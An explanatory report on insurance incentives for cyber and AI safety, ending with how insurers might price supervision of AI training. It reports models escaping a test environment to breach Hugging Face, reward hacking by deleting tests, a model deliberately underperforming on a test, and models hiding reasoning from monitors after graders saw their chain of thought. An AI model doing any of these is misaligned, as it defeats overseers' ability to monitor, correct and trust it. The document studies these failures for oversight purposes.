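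Court records are a poor guide to how often insurers refuse claims or cancel policies because they leave out disputes that end early. If ICS had accepted the cancellation in June instead of August, there would have been no lawsuit and no news coverage. Insurers could publish how many claims they receive each year, how many they refuse over a missing control, and how many policies they cancel. Brokers could publish the same figures for their clients, and would have less reason to understate refusals and cancellations.

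### The audit game

Even a rare audit could keep firms honest if the penalty were large enough. Panda and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to work out how often an insurer should check. The game has two players, a firm and an insurer, and it runs as follows:

1. Some firms have a control, such as a firewall, and others don't. The share that has it is φ (phi). Each firm knows whether it has the control, but the insurer knows only φ.
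2. The firm decides whether to claim the discount, d. The insurer grants it without checking.
3. The firm may have a breach that costs l, which the policy covers in full. The yearly chance is β (beta) without the control, and lower with it.
4. If there is a breach, the insurer either pays l at once or spends a on an audit.
5. If the audit finds the control, the insurer pays l as well. If it doesn't, the insurer pays nothing and the firm bears the loss.

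A firm with the control always claims the discount, since it has nothing to fear from an audit. Suppose that every firm without the control claims it too. The insurer then faces a chance of 1 − φ that the firm lied, and an audit is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs:

(1 − φ) × l > a, which is the same as φ < (l − a) ÷ l

If φ is above that threshold, the insurer never audits and every firm claims the discount, whether or not it has the control. With the loss of $170,000 from the firewall example, the threshold is 97% when an audit costs $5,000 and 41% when it costs $100,000. At the higher cost, if half of an insurer's clients are honest, auditing a claim would save it $85,000 on average but cost $100,000, so it pays claims without auditing, even those from firms that lied.

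Below the threshold, no fixed rule is stable. If the insurer audited every claim, firms would stop lying, so it would have no reason to audit, and firms would start lying again. The game settles where firms lie just often enough for an audit to break even, and the insurer audits just often enough to make lying pointless. For a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about its average gain, the second condition is:

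audit rate = d ÷ (β × l) = $908 ÷ (0.015 × $170,000) = 36%

A firm that lies gains $908 for certain, but it would lose an average of $2,550 a year if the insurer audited every claim. Auditing 36% of claims cancels the gain. A lower rate would deter a cautious firm, which gives a $170,000 loss more weight than its average cost. Smaller discounts also require fewer audits. One control in ten might earn a 5% discount, worth about $182, and auditing 7% of claims would remove the gain from lying about it.

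Auditing at these rates would be cheap. At $5,000 an audit, the 36% rate costs the insurer about $27 per policy each year.

### Two corrections to the thresholds

Panda and colleagues set the threshold using the share of honest firms among all those that claim the discount. But an insurer audits only firms that have had a breach, and if the control works, honest firms have fewer breaches. Suppose 1,000 firms say they have a firewall that cuts the chance of a breach from 1.5% to 0.3%, but only half of them do. The insurer would expect 1.5 claims from the honest half and 7.5 from the liars, so about 83% of the claims would come from firms that lied.

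The table shows how much this raises the share of honest firms above which the insurer stops auditing. The 31% reduction is Marsh McLennan's figure for MFA, and the 80% reduction is the figure for the firewall.

| Cost of an audit | Threshold in the original model | If the control cuts breaches by 31% | If the control cuts breaches by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| $100,000 | 41% | 50% | 78% |

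An audit probably costs nearer the low end after a serious attack, because someone has to find out how the attacker got in before the firm can safely restart, and the insurer often pays for that work. The $860,000 that Columbia spent on the response to the Cottage breach covered, among other things, forensic experts who inspected the hospitals' systems and looked for the cause. Checking a few answers against their findings would cost little more, if lawyers don't keep the report from the insurer.

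Both corrections suggest that insurers should check more often than the original model implies. A firm making a large ransomware claim should expect someone to compare its application with the investigators' report. But an insurer will pay a small claim without checking. If a clerk pays a false invoice for $20,000, even a $25,000 audit would cost more than the insurer could save.

### What the game leaves out

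Panda and colleagues count both careless and fraudulent firms as misrepresenting their security. But a finance director who mistakenly believes that MFA covers every server isn't weighing $908 against the risk of an audit, so no audit rate will deter the mistake. Clearer questions would prevent more of these errors than audits would. Cancelling the policy can harm such a firm as much as one that lied.

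The model also assumes that an insurer that finds a missing control pays nothing, but the insurer may have to go to court, as Columbia did twice. Suppose an insurer expects to win only half its disputes and spends $50,000 on lawyers for each one. Its average saving from catching a false answer falls from $170,000 to $35,000. A $5,000 audit would then be worthwhile only if more than one claimant in seven had lied, instead of one in 34. Because firms would know that they might win in court, the audit rate needed to deter them would double to 71%.

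An insurer also has a reputation to protect. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, the Lloyd's underwriter Cuthbert Heath promised to pay all claims in full, without auditing them. Woods and Moore describe insurance as essentially a promise to pay, and suggest that insurers may pay claims from firms with poor security to keep clients' trust. They also think somebody, perhaps a regulator or a consumer group, should watch for insurers that use security rules as an excuse to avoid paying.

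Refusing claims too often could also weaken the incentive to be careful. Companies that take card payments must follow security rules set by the card industry. Woods and Moore write that investigators have found violations of these rules after nearly every high-profile theft of card data, and that this has made companies less motivated to spend money on following them. A firm that expects any investigator to find some fault will see little benefit in fixing most of its faults. An insurer would do better to refuse claims only over a few clear controls, and to apply a causal test like the one in Hamilton's policy.

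Controls can lapse after a firm signs, but the model treats them as fixed from the start. A firm might have MFA everywhere in April and exempt one server in June. Its application was true, so the insurer has little ground to cancel the policy, and can refuse a claim over the lapse only if the policy required the firm to keep the control running. That requirement is strict because almost any large network will have a gap on some day of the year.

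The game models lying to get a discount, but firms may also lie to meet an insurer's minimum requirements for coverage. For example, a supplier may need a policy because its customer insists on cyber insurance. Lying could still win it the customer's contract even if the insurer were certain to audit after every breach, which would make the policy worthless to the supplier in a breach.

### False answers in the claims data

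Checking only firms that file claims can also distort the evidence an insurer uses to set prices. Suppose 1,000 firms report having a control, but 100 of them don't have it. Another 100 firms truthfully report that they lack it. Assume the control does nothing, so every group has a 2% claim rate.

The insurer gets 20 claims from the first group and 2 from the second. The control's signal strength is 1, which is correct because the control has no effect. The insurer's investigators then find that 2 of the 20 claimants had given false answers, and the insurer moves them to the group without the control. That group now has 4 claims among 102 firms, while the other has 18 among 998. The signal strength rises to about 2.2, higher than Marsh McLennan's score for MFA.

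The error arises because the 98 liars who had no claim are still in the wrong group. To avoid it, an insurer should either use the original answers, uncorrected, when it calculates prices, or check a random sample of clients that haven't made a claim. Auditing 200 clients at $5,000 each would cost $1 million, but the insurer would also learn how many of its clients' answers are false, which it needs to know to decide how often to audit.

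## How insurers cover AI now, and the dispute over whether they can make it safer

After two decades of cyber claims, insurers still struggle to price a firm's security. They know far less about losses from AI, so many have excluded AI from the policies they already sell. A few sell policies written for AI, and some of the people behind those policies argue that insurers can make AI safer, as they did with buildings and nuclear plants.

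### Taking AI out of general policies

Many businesses have AI cover that their insurers didn't intend to provide. Insurers wrote most of their liability and cyber policies before generative AI became common, so the policies neither include nor exclude it. This is known as silent cover. AI agents carry out tasks, such as moving money, with little human oversight. According to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the study *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to these agents in silent cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the study, sells AI insurance, and some people in the industry think its warnings are overstated.

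Insurers are moving to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 news report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so. More than 60 insurance groups have filed such requests, most of them using standard wording released in January 2026. That wording lets an insurer exclude injuries, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI.

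The 80% is a share of requests, not of policies or losses. An insurer with an approved exclusion doesn't have to use it, and AIG, which filed for one, has said it has no current plans to. The widest wording comes from the insurer W.R. Berkley, which would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a customer slipped on a wet shop floor and alleged that AI scheduling software had cancelled the cleaner, this wording could let the shop's insurer refuse the claim even if the allegation were false.

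CSIS also reproduces a table of 14 kinds of AI risk and eight types of corporate policy, in which the policy excludes the risk in 90 of the 112 combinations. This makes cover look scarcer than it is, because a firm needs only one policy to cover each risk. For example, cyber policies still cover privacy breaches that involve AI, and employment policies still cover discrimination by hiring software. CSIS quotes two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think fears about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted" because existing policies already pay some AI claims.

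*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) suggests that insurers' retreat from covering AI could make it safer, because firms that lost cover would want clearer safety standards and the market would reward those that used AI responsibly. That could happen if insurers offered cover again to firms that met a standard. Hamilton's policy excluded losses caused by missing MFA, so the city could have regained cover by installing it. Berkley's exclusion applies however carefully a firm uses AI, so better practices would not restore its cover.

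### Policies written for AI

CSIS describes several products that cover AI explicitly. Five of them show the range:

| Product | Who buys it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure (since 2018) | Firms that depend on a particular AI system, such as a mortgage-screening tool | The system's performance falling below an agreed level |
| Armilla | Firms that deploy AI | Poor performance, false or inaccurate output, breaches of regulations |
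| AIUC | Firms with AI agents, such as the voice-AI company ElevenLabs | Losses from AI agents |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | Medium-sized and large firms that use generative AI | Lawsuits over generative AI |
| AXA XL's endorsement to its cyber policy (since October 2024) | Firms that develop or deploy their own generative AI model | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act |

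Armilla covers up to $25 million per client and AIUC up to $50 million. Established insurers are also adding AI coverage to their ordinary policies, as CFC did for seven product lines in June 2026.

Munich Re has the most direct method of inspection. It evaluates the system itself against a target agreed with the client, such as a maximum error rate. For example, if a lender's screening tool should make mistakes on no more than 5% of applications and the measured rate reaches 9%, the policy pays, and nobody has to establish who was careless. The method suits a system with one narrow task and a clear right answer, but would be hard to apply to an agent that answers email, books travel and writes code.

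AIUC insures only firms with a certificate for AIUC-1, its own safety and reliability standard for AI agents. Outside evaluators test against the standard every quarter, so AIUC gets new information more often than a cyber insurer that relies on a yearly form. Beazley, a large cyber insurer, asks applicants structured questions about how they govern their use of AI. This is closer to a traditional application form and has the same weaknesses. CSIS describes the policies of Armilla, Testudo and AXA XL but not their inspections.

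### Questions about training

None of the inspections that CSIS describes covers how people or other AI systems supervised a model during training. Munich Re measures a finished system, AIUC's evaluators test agents, and Beazley asks about the client's governance. AXA XL comes closest, because it covers firms that develop their own models and includes attacks that corrupt the training data. CSIS thinks that when a client controls its model, an insurer can check where the data came from and how the client validated the model. But a client could keep excellent records of its data and still judge the model's answers carelessly during training.

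Most buyers of AI insurance could not answer questions about how the model was trained. A firm that builds a customer-service agent on an OpenAI model, for example, didn't train that model and has no right to inspect the training process. Only the developer has that information, and it isn't applying for the policy.

Harm can also occur before there is any product to inspect. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment when the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A quarterly test of a deployed agent would not have caught this. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* notes that most cyber policies require a human intruder or malicious code that a human deployed, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face's insurance would cover the breach.

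### What frontier developers can buy

The few companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, can buy much less insurance than their lawsuits might require. In October 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the policy, reported that the broker Aon had arranged cover of up to $300 million for OpenAI against emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, five times the reported limit of OpenAI's policy. CSIS gives that limit but not what the insurers asked before agreeing to the cover.

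Developers also hold ordinary business policies. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects these to pay for most of the small accidents seen so far, such as faulty advice from a chatbot. For catastrophes, though, he considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payment for any single error at far less than the policy's total limit. (Cristian Trout now works at AIUC, which did not fund this research.)

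The remaining option is self-insurance. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. A captive can help a firm set money aside, but it is poorly suited to inspecting the firm that owns it.

Developers have also passed much of the risk to their customers. Except in intellectual property disputes, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a firm paid $60,000 in fees and its AI agent wired $2 million to a fraudster, the firm could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. Such limits are one reason that buyers of AI insurance are mostly firms that use models rather than firms that train them. These contracts bind only customers, though, so anyone else harmed by a model can still sue the developer.

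### The argument that insurers won't make AI safer

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, think that AI insurance will repeat the history of cyber insurance. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they argue that because companies facing new liability will buy insurance against it, liability will make AI safer only if insurers reward safe companies. They give three main reasons to doubt that insurers will.

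First, insurers have little data on losses from AI. Companies have little reason to publicise their failures, so the known incidents are the ones they couldn't hide. The losses also vary too widely for an insurer to calculate a useful average. CSIS lists losses from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada paid after its chatbot misled a passenger, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. Even good records would soon be out of date, because the systems change so fast. Cyber insurers had years of claims data by 2019 and still failed to predict the surge in ransomware.

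Their second reason is that assessing an AI system is expensive, because it takes specialists whom most insurers don't employ. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that brokers and clients will press insurers to keep assessments light, and that there is little agreement on which safeguards to require.

Third, many firms may have losses at the same time because they use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the invented one from earlier sections, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $400,000 claim and a yearly premium of $16,000. The insurer collects $16 million a year. If the claims are independent, it pays an average of $8 million a year, and between $4 million and $12 million in most years. If instead all the firms use one model with a 2% yearly chance of failing for everyone at once, the average yearly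 cost is the same, but a failure leaves the insurer owing $400 million, or 25 years of premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to protect themselves by excluding such events or limiting how much cover they sell, as the market has done so far.

They conclude that insurers will price by size and industry, so a developer that invests in safety will pay the same as one that doesn't. They want governments to set rules in advance, starting by requiring audits, tests and reports of AI harms.

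Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber pricing is a little too pessimistic. More than half of the rate schedules that Romanosky and colleagues studied adjusted premiums for security, though usually only slightly. The cost of assessment is also a weaker objection for frontier developers than for small firms. A $20,000 audit makes no sense for a client that pays $16,000 a year, but an insurer with $300 million at stake can afford to send a team of engineers. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can do better with narrow risks, such as crashes of self-driving cars, where accidents are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count them.

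### The fire and nuclear precedents

The opposing case comes largely from people with a stake in AI insurance. Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded AIUC and that Trout was consulting for it. Kvist was a product lead at Anthropic, and Dattani ran operations at METR, a nonprofit that, according to Fortune (2025), evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. They have a financial interest in the argument, but they also know more than most insurers about how developers work.

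People who think insurers can make AI safer begin with Philadelphia, where closely packed wooden houses kept burning down in the 1700s. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which encouraged people to build in brick, spread advice on preventing fires, and improved firefighters' equipment. Insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which tests electrical products, and in 1959 they set up an institute whose crash ratings influenced car design. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout (2026) explains why an insurer might support precautions that householders would not take themselves. A brick house also protects its neighbours, which doesn't benefit its owner, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house.

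The fire example supports Schwarcz and Wolff in one respect. American fire codes come mainly from private bodies, and fire insurers founded the most important one in 1896. Insurers wrote many of the rules and used their prices to reinforce them, but they relied on state and local governments to adopt them as law.

Trout's best evidence that insurers can manage without claims data comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s insurers had seen few accidents, yet they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years, and Trout says the insurers were roughly right. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' estimate means a serious incident every four years, and the government's means one every 200. Trout doesn't define a serious incident, so it is hard to tell whether the two estimates counted the same kind of accident.

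Nuclear insurers also inspect plants, rate their safety and model possible accidents. Trout credits them with much of the tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, monitored the same plants throughout, so the insurers' effect can't be separated from the government's. The record shows that insurers' inspections can work alongside strict rules, but not that they can replace them.

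### Inspection in place of claims data

Trout and the sceptics disagree most about whether an insurer can learn enough by inspecting an AI system. For catastrophes, the insurer has to rely on inspection, because waiting for claims would take far too long. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of no disaster in ten years is still 36%, so an insurer that had seen none in that time could not tell this industry from a much safer one.

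Trout thinks AI is easier to inspect than nuclear power was, because testers can attack a working system cheaply and repeatedly (red-teaming). Nobody can do that to a live reactor. But an insurer can't set a price from test results alone. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in 20 of 10,000 trials, the insurer still needs to know how often real users create those conditions and what each mistake would cost. AIUC could begin to answer this by publishing how claim rates differ between agents with good and bad scores, as Marsh McLennan did for security controls.

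Tests can also mislead if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. Trout alludes to this when he says that AI risk is less adversarial than cyber risk, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators". The systems an insurer most needed to detect would be the hardest to detect. Limited access is another obstacle. Anthropic allows only vetted users to work with its Mythos model, and CSIS cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that insurers could only "price uncertainty rather than risk" for such models.

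Trout argues that if insurers can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones, they could still charge by the amount of use, and the higher prices would restrain an industry that is expanding too quickly. This effect is weaker than the one he hopes for. At a premium of $1 per 1,000 tasks, a developer that halved its number of tasks would halve its bill, but one that made each task half as dangerous would save nothing.

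Both sides want better incident data. Schwarcz and Wolff want reporting to be compulsory, and Trout says insurers must share standardised records. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

### Whether liability is large enough

A developer has little reason to insure against harm that it won't have to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's commentary on California policy, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), warned that insurance "likely will not work without liability". Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when nobody agrees on what careful development looks like. California's 2025 law on frontier AI adds little pressure because it limits penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1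 billion in damage, although victims can still sue.

Liability gives developers too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, even when they would clearly be at fault. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed the limit of any plausible insurance policy, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be two million instead. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) propose compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, so that victims need not prove carelessness. For risks too large to insure, they would expand punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss.

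Strict liability also has a cost. Mark Geistfeld points out in an abstract on LexBlog that many victims already have health insurance, so if developers must insure the same injuries, customers pay for that cover again through higher prices. Whether the extra expense is worthwhile depends on how many injuries strict liability would prevent.

The amount of cover also determines how much an insurer will spend on inspection. If a developer had a 1% yearly chance of an accident that causes $20 billion in harm, the expected harm would be $200 million a year. An insurer with a $300 million limit would expect to pay $3 million a year, so it would lose money by spending more than that on inspection, even if inspection removed the risk entirely. With a $10 billion limit, it could justify spending up to $100 million a year. Policies of the size that OpenAI reportedly holds can pay for a small team of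 inspectors, which is far less scrutiny than the possible harm would warrant.

Trout's main concerns are that developers are racing for customers, that rivals benefit from any safety research they pay for, and that founders tend to be overconfident. He is less concerned about developers' ability to pay damages, since the largest have enormous assets. He recommends a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophes, which would bar developers from relying on their own captive insurers. He also favours no-fault liability, because insurers otherwise find it cheaper to pay lawyers to dispute blame than to prevent accidents.

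### Holding a standard against competitors

An AI insurer that demands expensive safeguards can lose clients to one that doesn't, as cyber insurers do in a soft market. AIUC writes its own standard and sells the insurance that depends on it, so it loses a premium whenever a client fails to meet the standard. It still has a reason to be strict, because it would have to pay for unsafe clients' accidents, but that reason weakens if other insurers bear most of the losses. The insurance market alone is unlikely to correct a lax standard quickly, because serious accidents are rare and a lax insurer may look more profitable for years.

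One remedy is to license the inspectors. From July 2027, Connecticut will allow up to five independent organisations to verify AI systems, and their verification will carry some weight as evidence in court. CSIS recommends licensing in research sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea. Licensing would make it harder for an inspector to win business by being lenient, but Connecticut's scheme is voluntary, so a developer that wants to hide problems can choose not to take part.

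Trout proposes removing the competition, either by having frontier developers form a mutual, as Philadelphia's householders did, or by having the government push insurers into a single joint company. American nuclear power has both kinds of insurer. With no rival to undercut it, such an insurer could keep its requirements in a soft market. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that ordinary competition won't produce strict insurers for frontier AI, but they disagree about what the government should build instead.

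*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also raises the possibility of a mutual. As CSIS describes it, the report sketches a layered scheme with about $500 million of private cover, then an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions. It was inspired by the American nuclear scheme, in which the government stands behind both layers. CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme can be copied for AI in general, because there are about a hundred reactors in known places, while thousands of unrelated firms run the same AI model. That objection is weaker for a scheme limited to AI developers, since there are only a few of them.

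A mutual's inspectors would need to see the most closely guarded work of competing developers, who might fear that their secrets would leak to rivals. Trout notes that antitrust law would prevent a mutual from excluding developers arbitrarily. He thinks it would be independent enough because no single member could control its board. But if five developers had one vote each, three that found a requirement too expensive could vote it down.

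## Pricing the supervision of AI during training

The AI insurers described so far inspect finished systems and how their clients govern them. A model's behavior also depends on how its developer supervised its training, but an underwriter would have far less information for pricing that supervision than a cyber insurer has about MFA.

### What supervision during training involves

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The grader can be a simple program, a person or another AI model.

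Training-time supervision means checking a model's work during training, when the judgments shape what the model learns. For example, a model that has to make a faulty program pass its tests might delete the tests instead. A grader that only counts failed tests will give it full marks, and training will make this kind of cheating, which developers call reward hacking, more common. A careless developer who looks only at the scores will see them rise and miss the problem. Careful developers read samples of the attempts, notice the deleted tests and correct the grader.

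Reading the attempts takes an enormous amount of work. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, says that the only general remedy for reward hacking so far was for people to watch for unintended behaviour, which was unlikely to scale. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses a training error at OpenAI, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research guesses that one model's training run may have involved ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text, each about three-quarters of an English word). Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 250,000 years to read that much. Reading a thousandth of it would still take 250 people a year.

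Other AI systems therefore have to do most of the checking, and they need expensive computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. Supervision also takes time. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass monitoring costs directly to customers, so those costs presumably reduce its profit.

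This effort leaves little trace outside the company. Suppose two developers each run a finished model through 10,000 trials, and each model makes three dangerous mistakes. One developer read thousands of training attempts and corrected every grader that rewarded cheating. The other read almost none and kept training until the results looked good. An insurer would see the same score for both models. Any difference would appear only in situations the trials left out, which developers do encounter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the existing pre-release tests had not captured.

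### A counterpart to the MFA question

One specific practice can illustrate how an underwriter might handle this. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for supervising reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use.

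One of the guidelines concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It helps with supervision because a model that is about to cheat will sometimes write that it plans to. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends hiding this reasoning from automated graders. If a grader penalizes a model for writing "I'll delete the tests", training may teach the model to stop deleting tests, or only to stop writing the sentence. In the second case, the model keeps cheating and its supervisors lose their best clue.

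Like MFA, the rule is specific, its purpose is easy to understand, and a developer can follow it in most places while breaking it in a few. An underwriter might first try asking, "Do automated graders see your models' reasoning during reinforcement learning?"

Two leading developers would have had trouble answering correctly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three occasions on which Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to the systems that scored them. In the largest, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed. OpenAI found the same kind of mistake after it built a detection tool and searched its past training runs. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored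 1.5% of attempts.

The table shows how an invented developer with an unnoticed 8% error would answer four versions of the question.

| Question | Honest answer | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have a rule that graders must not see reasoning? | Yes | What the developer intends |
| Did any grader see reasoning while you trained this model? | No | What the developer believes, which is wrong |
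| How many grader inputs did you check for reasoning? | None | The previous answer was a guess |
| May an outsider check 100 grader inputs chosen at random? | Yes | The error, almost certainly |

When an error affects 8% of inputs, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one exposed case. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the problem should have taken a few person-hours. Small errors are much harder to find. An earlier mistake at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, and a reviewer would have to look at about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding one of those. Redwood Research suggests an automatic test instead, which changes only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes.

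An underwriter would need some follow-up questions on scope:

- Which graders does the rule cover? A developer may have many teams building training tasks, and any of them could make the mistake. Redwood Research suspects that this is what happened at Anthropic and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks.
- What counts as reasoning? One of Redwood's researchers thinks that Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the answer itself, which the grader has to read.
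- When did an exposure happen? Training near the end of a run may have more influence on the finished model.
- Did the developer use text from older models? A new model that learns from the output of a model with this fault may pick up the fault.
- How does the developer look for exposures, and what did it do after finding one? It may have retrained the model, tested it or simply released it.

How much an answer matters also depends on how heavily the firm relies on the practice in question. Anthropic relied little on reading its models' reasoning when it argued that they were safe, so an exposure weakened its case less than it would weaken the case of a developer that relied heavily on reading it. Similarly, a firm with no remote access doesn't need MFA for it.

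### What a scan of the finished model could see

A cyber insurer can check part of an application form by scanning the firm's servers. The nearest equivalent for AI is to test the finished model, but the results can wrongly suggest either that the developer followed the grader rule or that it broke it.

A developer can break the rule without visibly affecting the test. OpenAI measured monitorability, roughly how well a monitor can spot bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and found that the score stayed fairly constant across the training stages that used the faulty graders. An insurer relying on the score would have missed the error.

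A model can also become harder to monitor even if its developer follows the rule perfectly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports on OpenAI's tests of whether its models can change their reasoning when told to, an ability that makes the reasoning less trustworthy. For medium-length reasoning, GPT-6 Astra managed this in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. These results don't show an underwriter that graders had been reading Astra's reasoning, because *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports an OpenAI study that found several other causes. Reinforcement learning can increase this ability, and so can training on text from other models. Better pretraining and some design changes also allow a model to solve more problems without writing anything down. The study describes its measures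 as imperfect, but they suggest that monitoring will get harder as models improve, regardless of what graders see.

An insurer that only wants to match its price to the risk might not need to know why a model scores badly. It could simply charge more for that model, much as it can give a discount for MFA without knowing whether MFA or careful management prevents the claims. That works only if the scores predict losses, which is difficult to judge. Astra, for example, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, yet it produced about half as many of the more serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found cases in which Astra deliberately did badly on a test.

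### About ten developers and no claims record

The earlier comparison of firms with and without MFA needed about 14,000 firms, but perhaps ten companies in the world train frontier models.

Suppose five of them supervise carefully and have a 1% yearly chance of a large claim, while the other five have a 2% chance. After ten years, there would be a 47% chance that the careless group had made more claims, so an insurer relying on claims history would identify the riskier group less than half the time. There would be a 35% chance that the two groups had made the same number of claims, usually none, and an 18% chance that the careful group had made more.

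Incidents that cause no insured loss are more common, and a developer could report how many it finds, but careful developers find more of them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. A developer without such monitoring might have recorded no incident. The same applies to the grader errors, since OpenAI found its own by building a tool to look for them. An insurer that charged more for each reported incident would therefore discourage developers from looking for incidents.

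The time a developer takes to detect an incident is a better measure. An insurer could arrange for a model to attempt a harmless escape without telling the monitoring staff the date, then record how long they take to respond. This would give the insurer some evidence about supervision even if no real accident had happened.

### Tying a harm to weak supervision

A cyber insurer can discover a false answer about MFA after an attack, because investigators look at how the attacker got in. Whether an insurer could discover false answers about AI supervision in the same way depends on when the harm occurs.

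If a loss occurs during training or testing, good records may be enough to judge whether better monitoring could have prevented it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. This suggests that better monitoring could have prevented the loss if someone had acted on the alert. However, OpenAI ran the test itself and knew what kind of attack to look for.

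Harm from a released model is much harder to trace. Suppose a model that runs a company's payments sends money to the wrong people for months, and nothing in its reasoning gives a warning. To blame the grader error, an investigator would have to establish three things:

1. Graders saw the model's reasoning during training.
2. This taught the model to leave out something that it would otherwise have written.
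3. Someone reading the fuller reasoning would have stopped the payments.

Records could settle the first. The second requires a comparison with the same model trained without the error. OpenAI made that comparison for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no change in the monitorability score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Few insurers could afford to retrain a frontier model to settle a claim.

Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that its error had probably done little damage, and thought the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. But he said the evidence couldn't rule out that the model had learned to stop mentioning dangerous goals. This could happen if the model mentioned them in one in a thousand of the affected attempts and the grader marked down only those. They would make up about 15 in every million of all attempts, far too few to change an overall score.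 He put the chance that the error had hidden something like this at roughly 3%. He also noted that a key fact, the amount of reinforcement learning in the run, was commercially secret, and that the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively. An insurer in a dispute over a $300 million claim would have to consider whether the reporting was selective.

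These difficulties affect how an insurer could word a policy. If it excluded only losses caused by exposed reasoning, as Hamilton's insurer excluded losses caused by missing MFA, it could almost never prove that exposed reasoning was the cause. If it excluded every loss at a developer that had broken the rule, as Columbia Casualty's wording might have allowed, it could have refused claims from both OpenAI and Anthropic because of mistakes that probably did little harm. A more workable condition would require the developer to run a specified check on its graders every month and keep the results. An investigator could verify that without explaining the model's behaviour.

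### What premium would pay for better supervision

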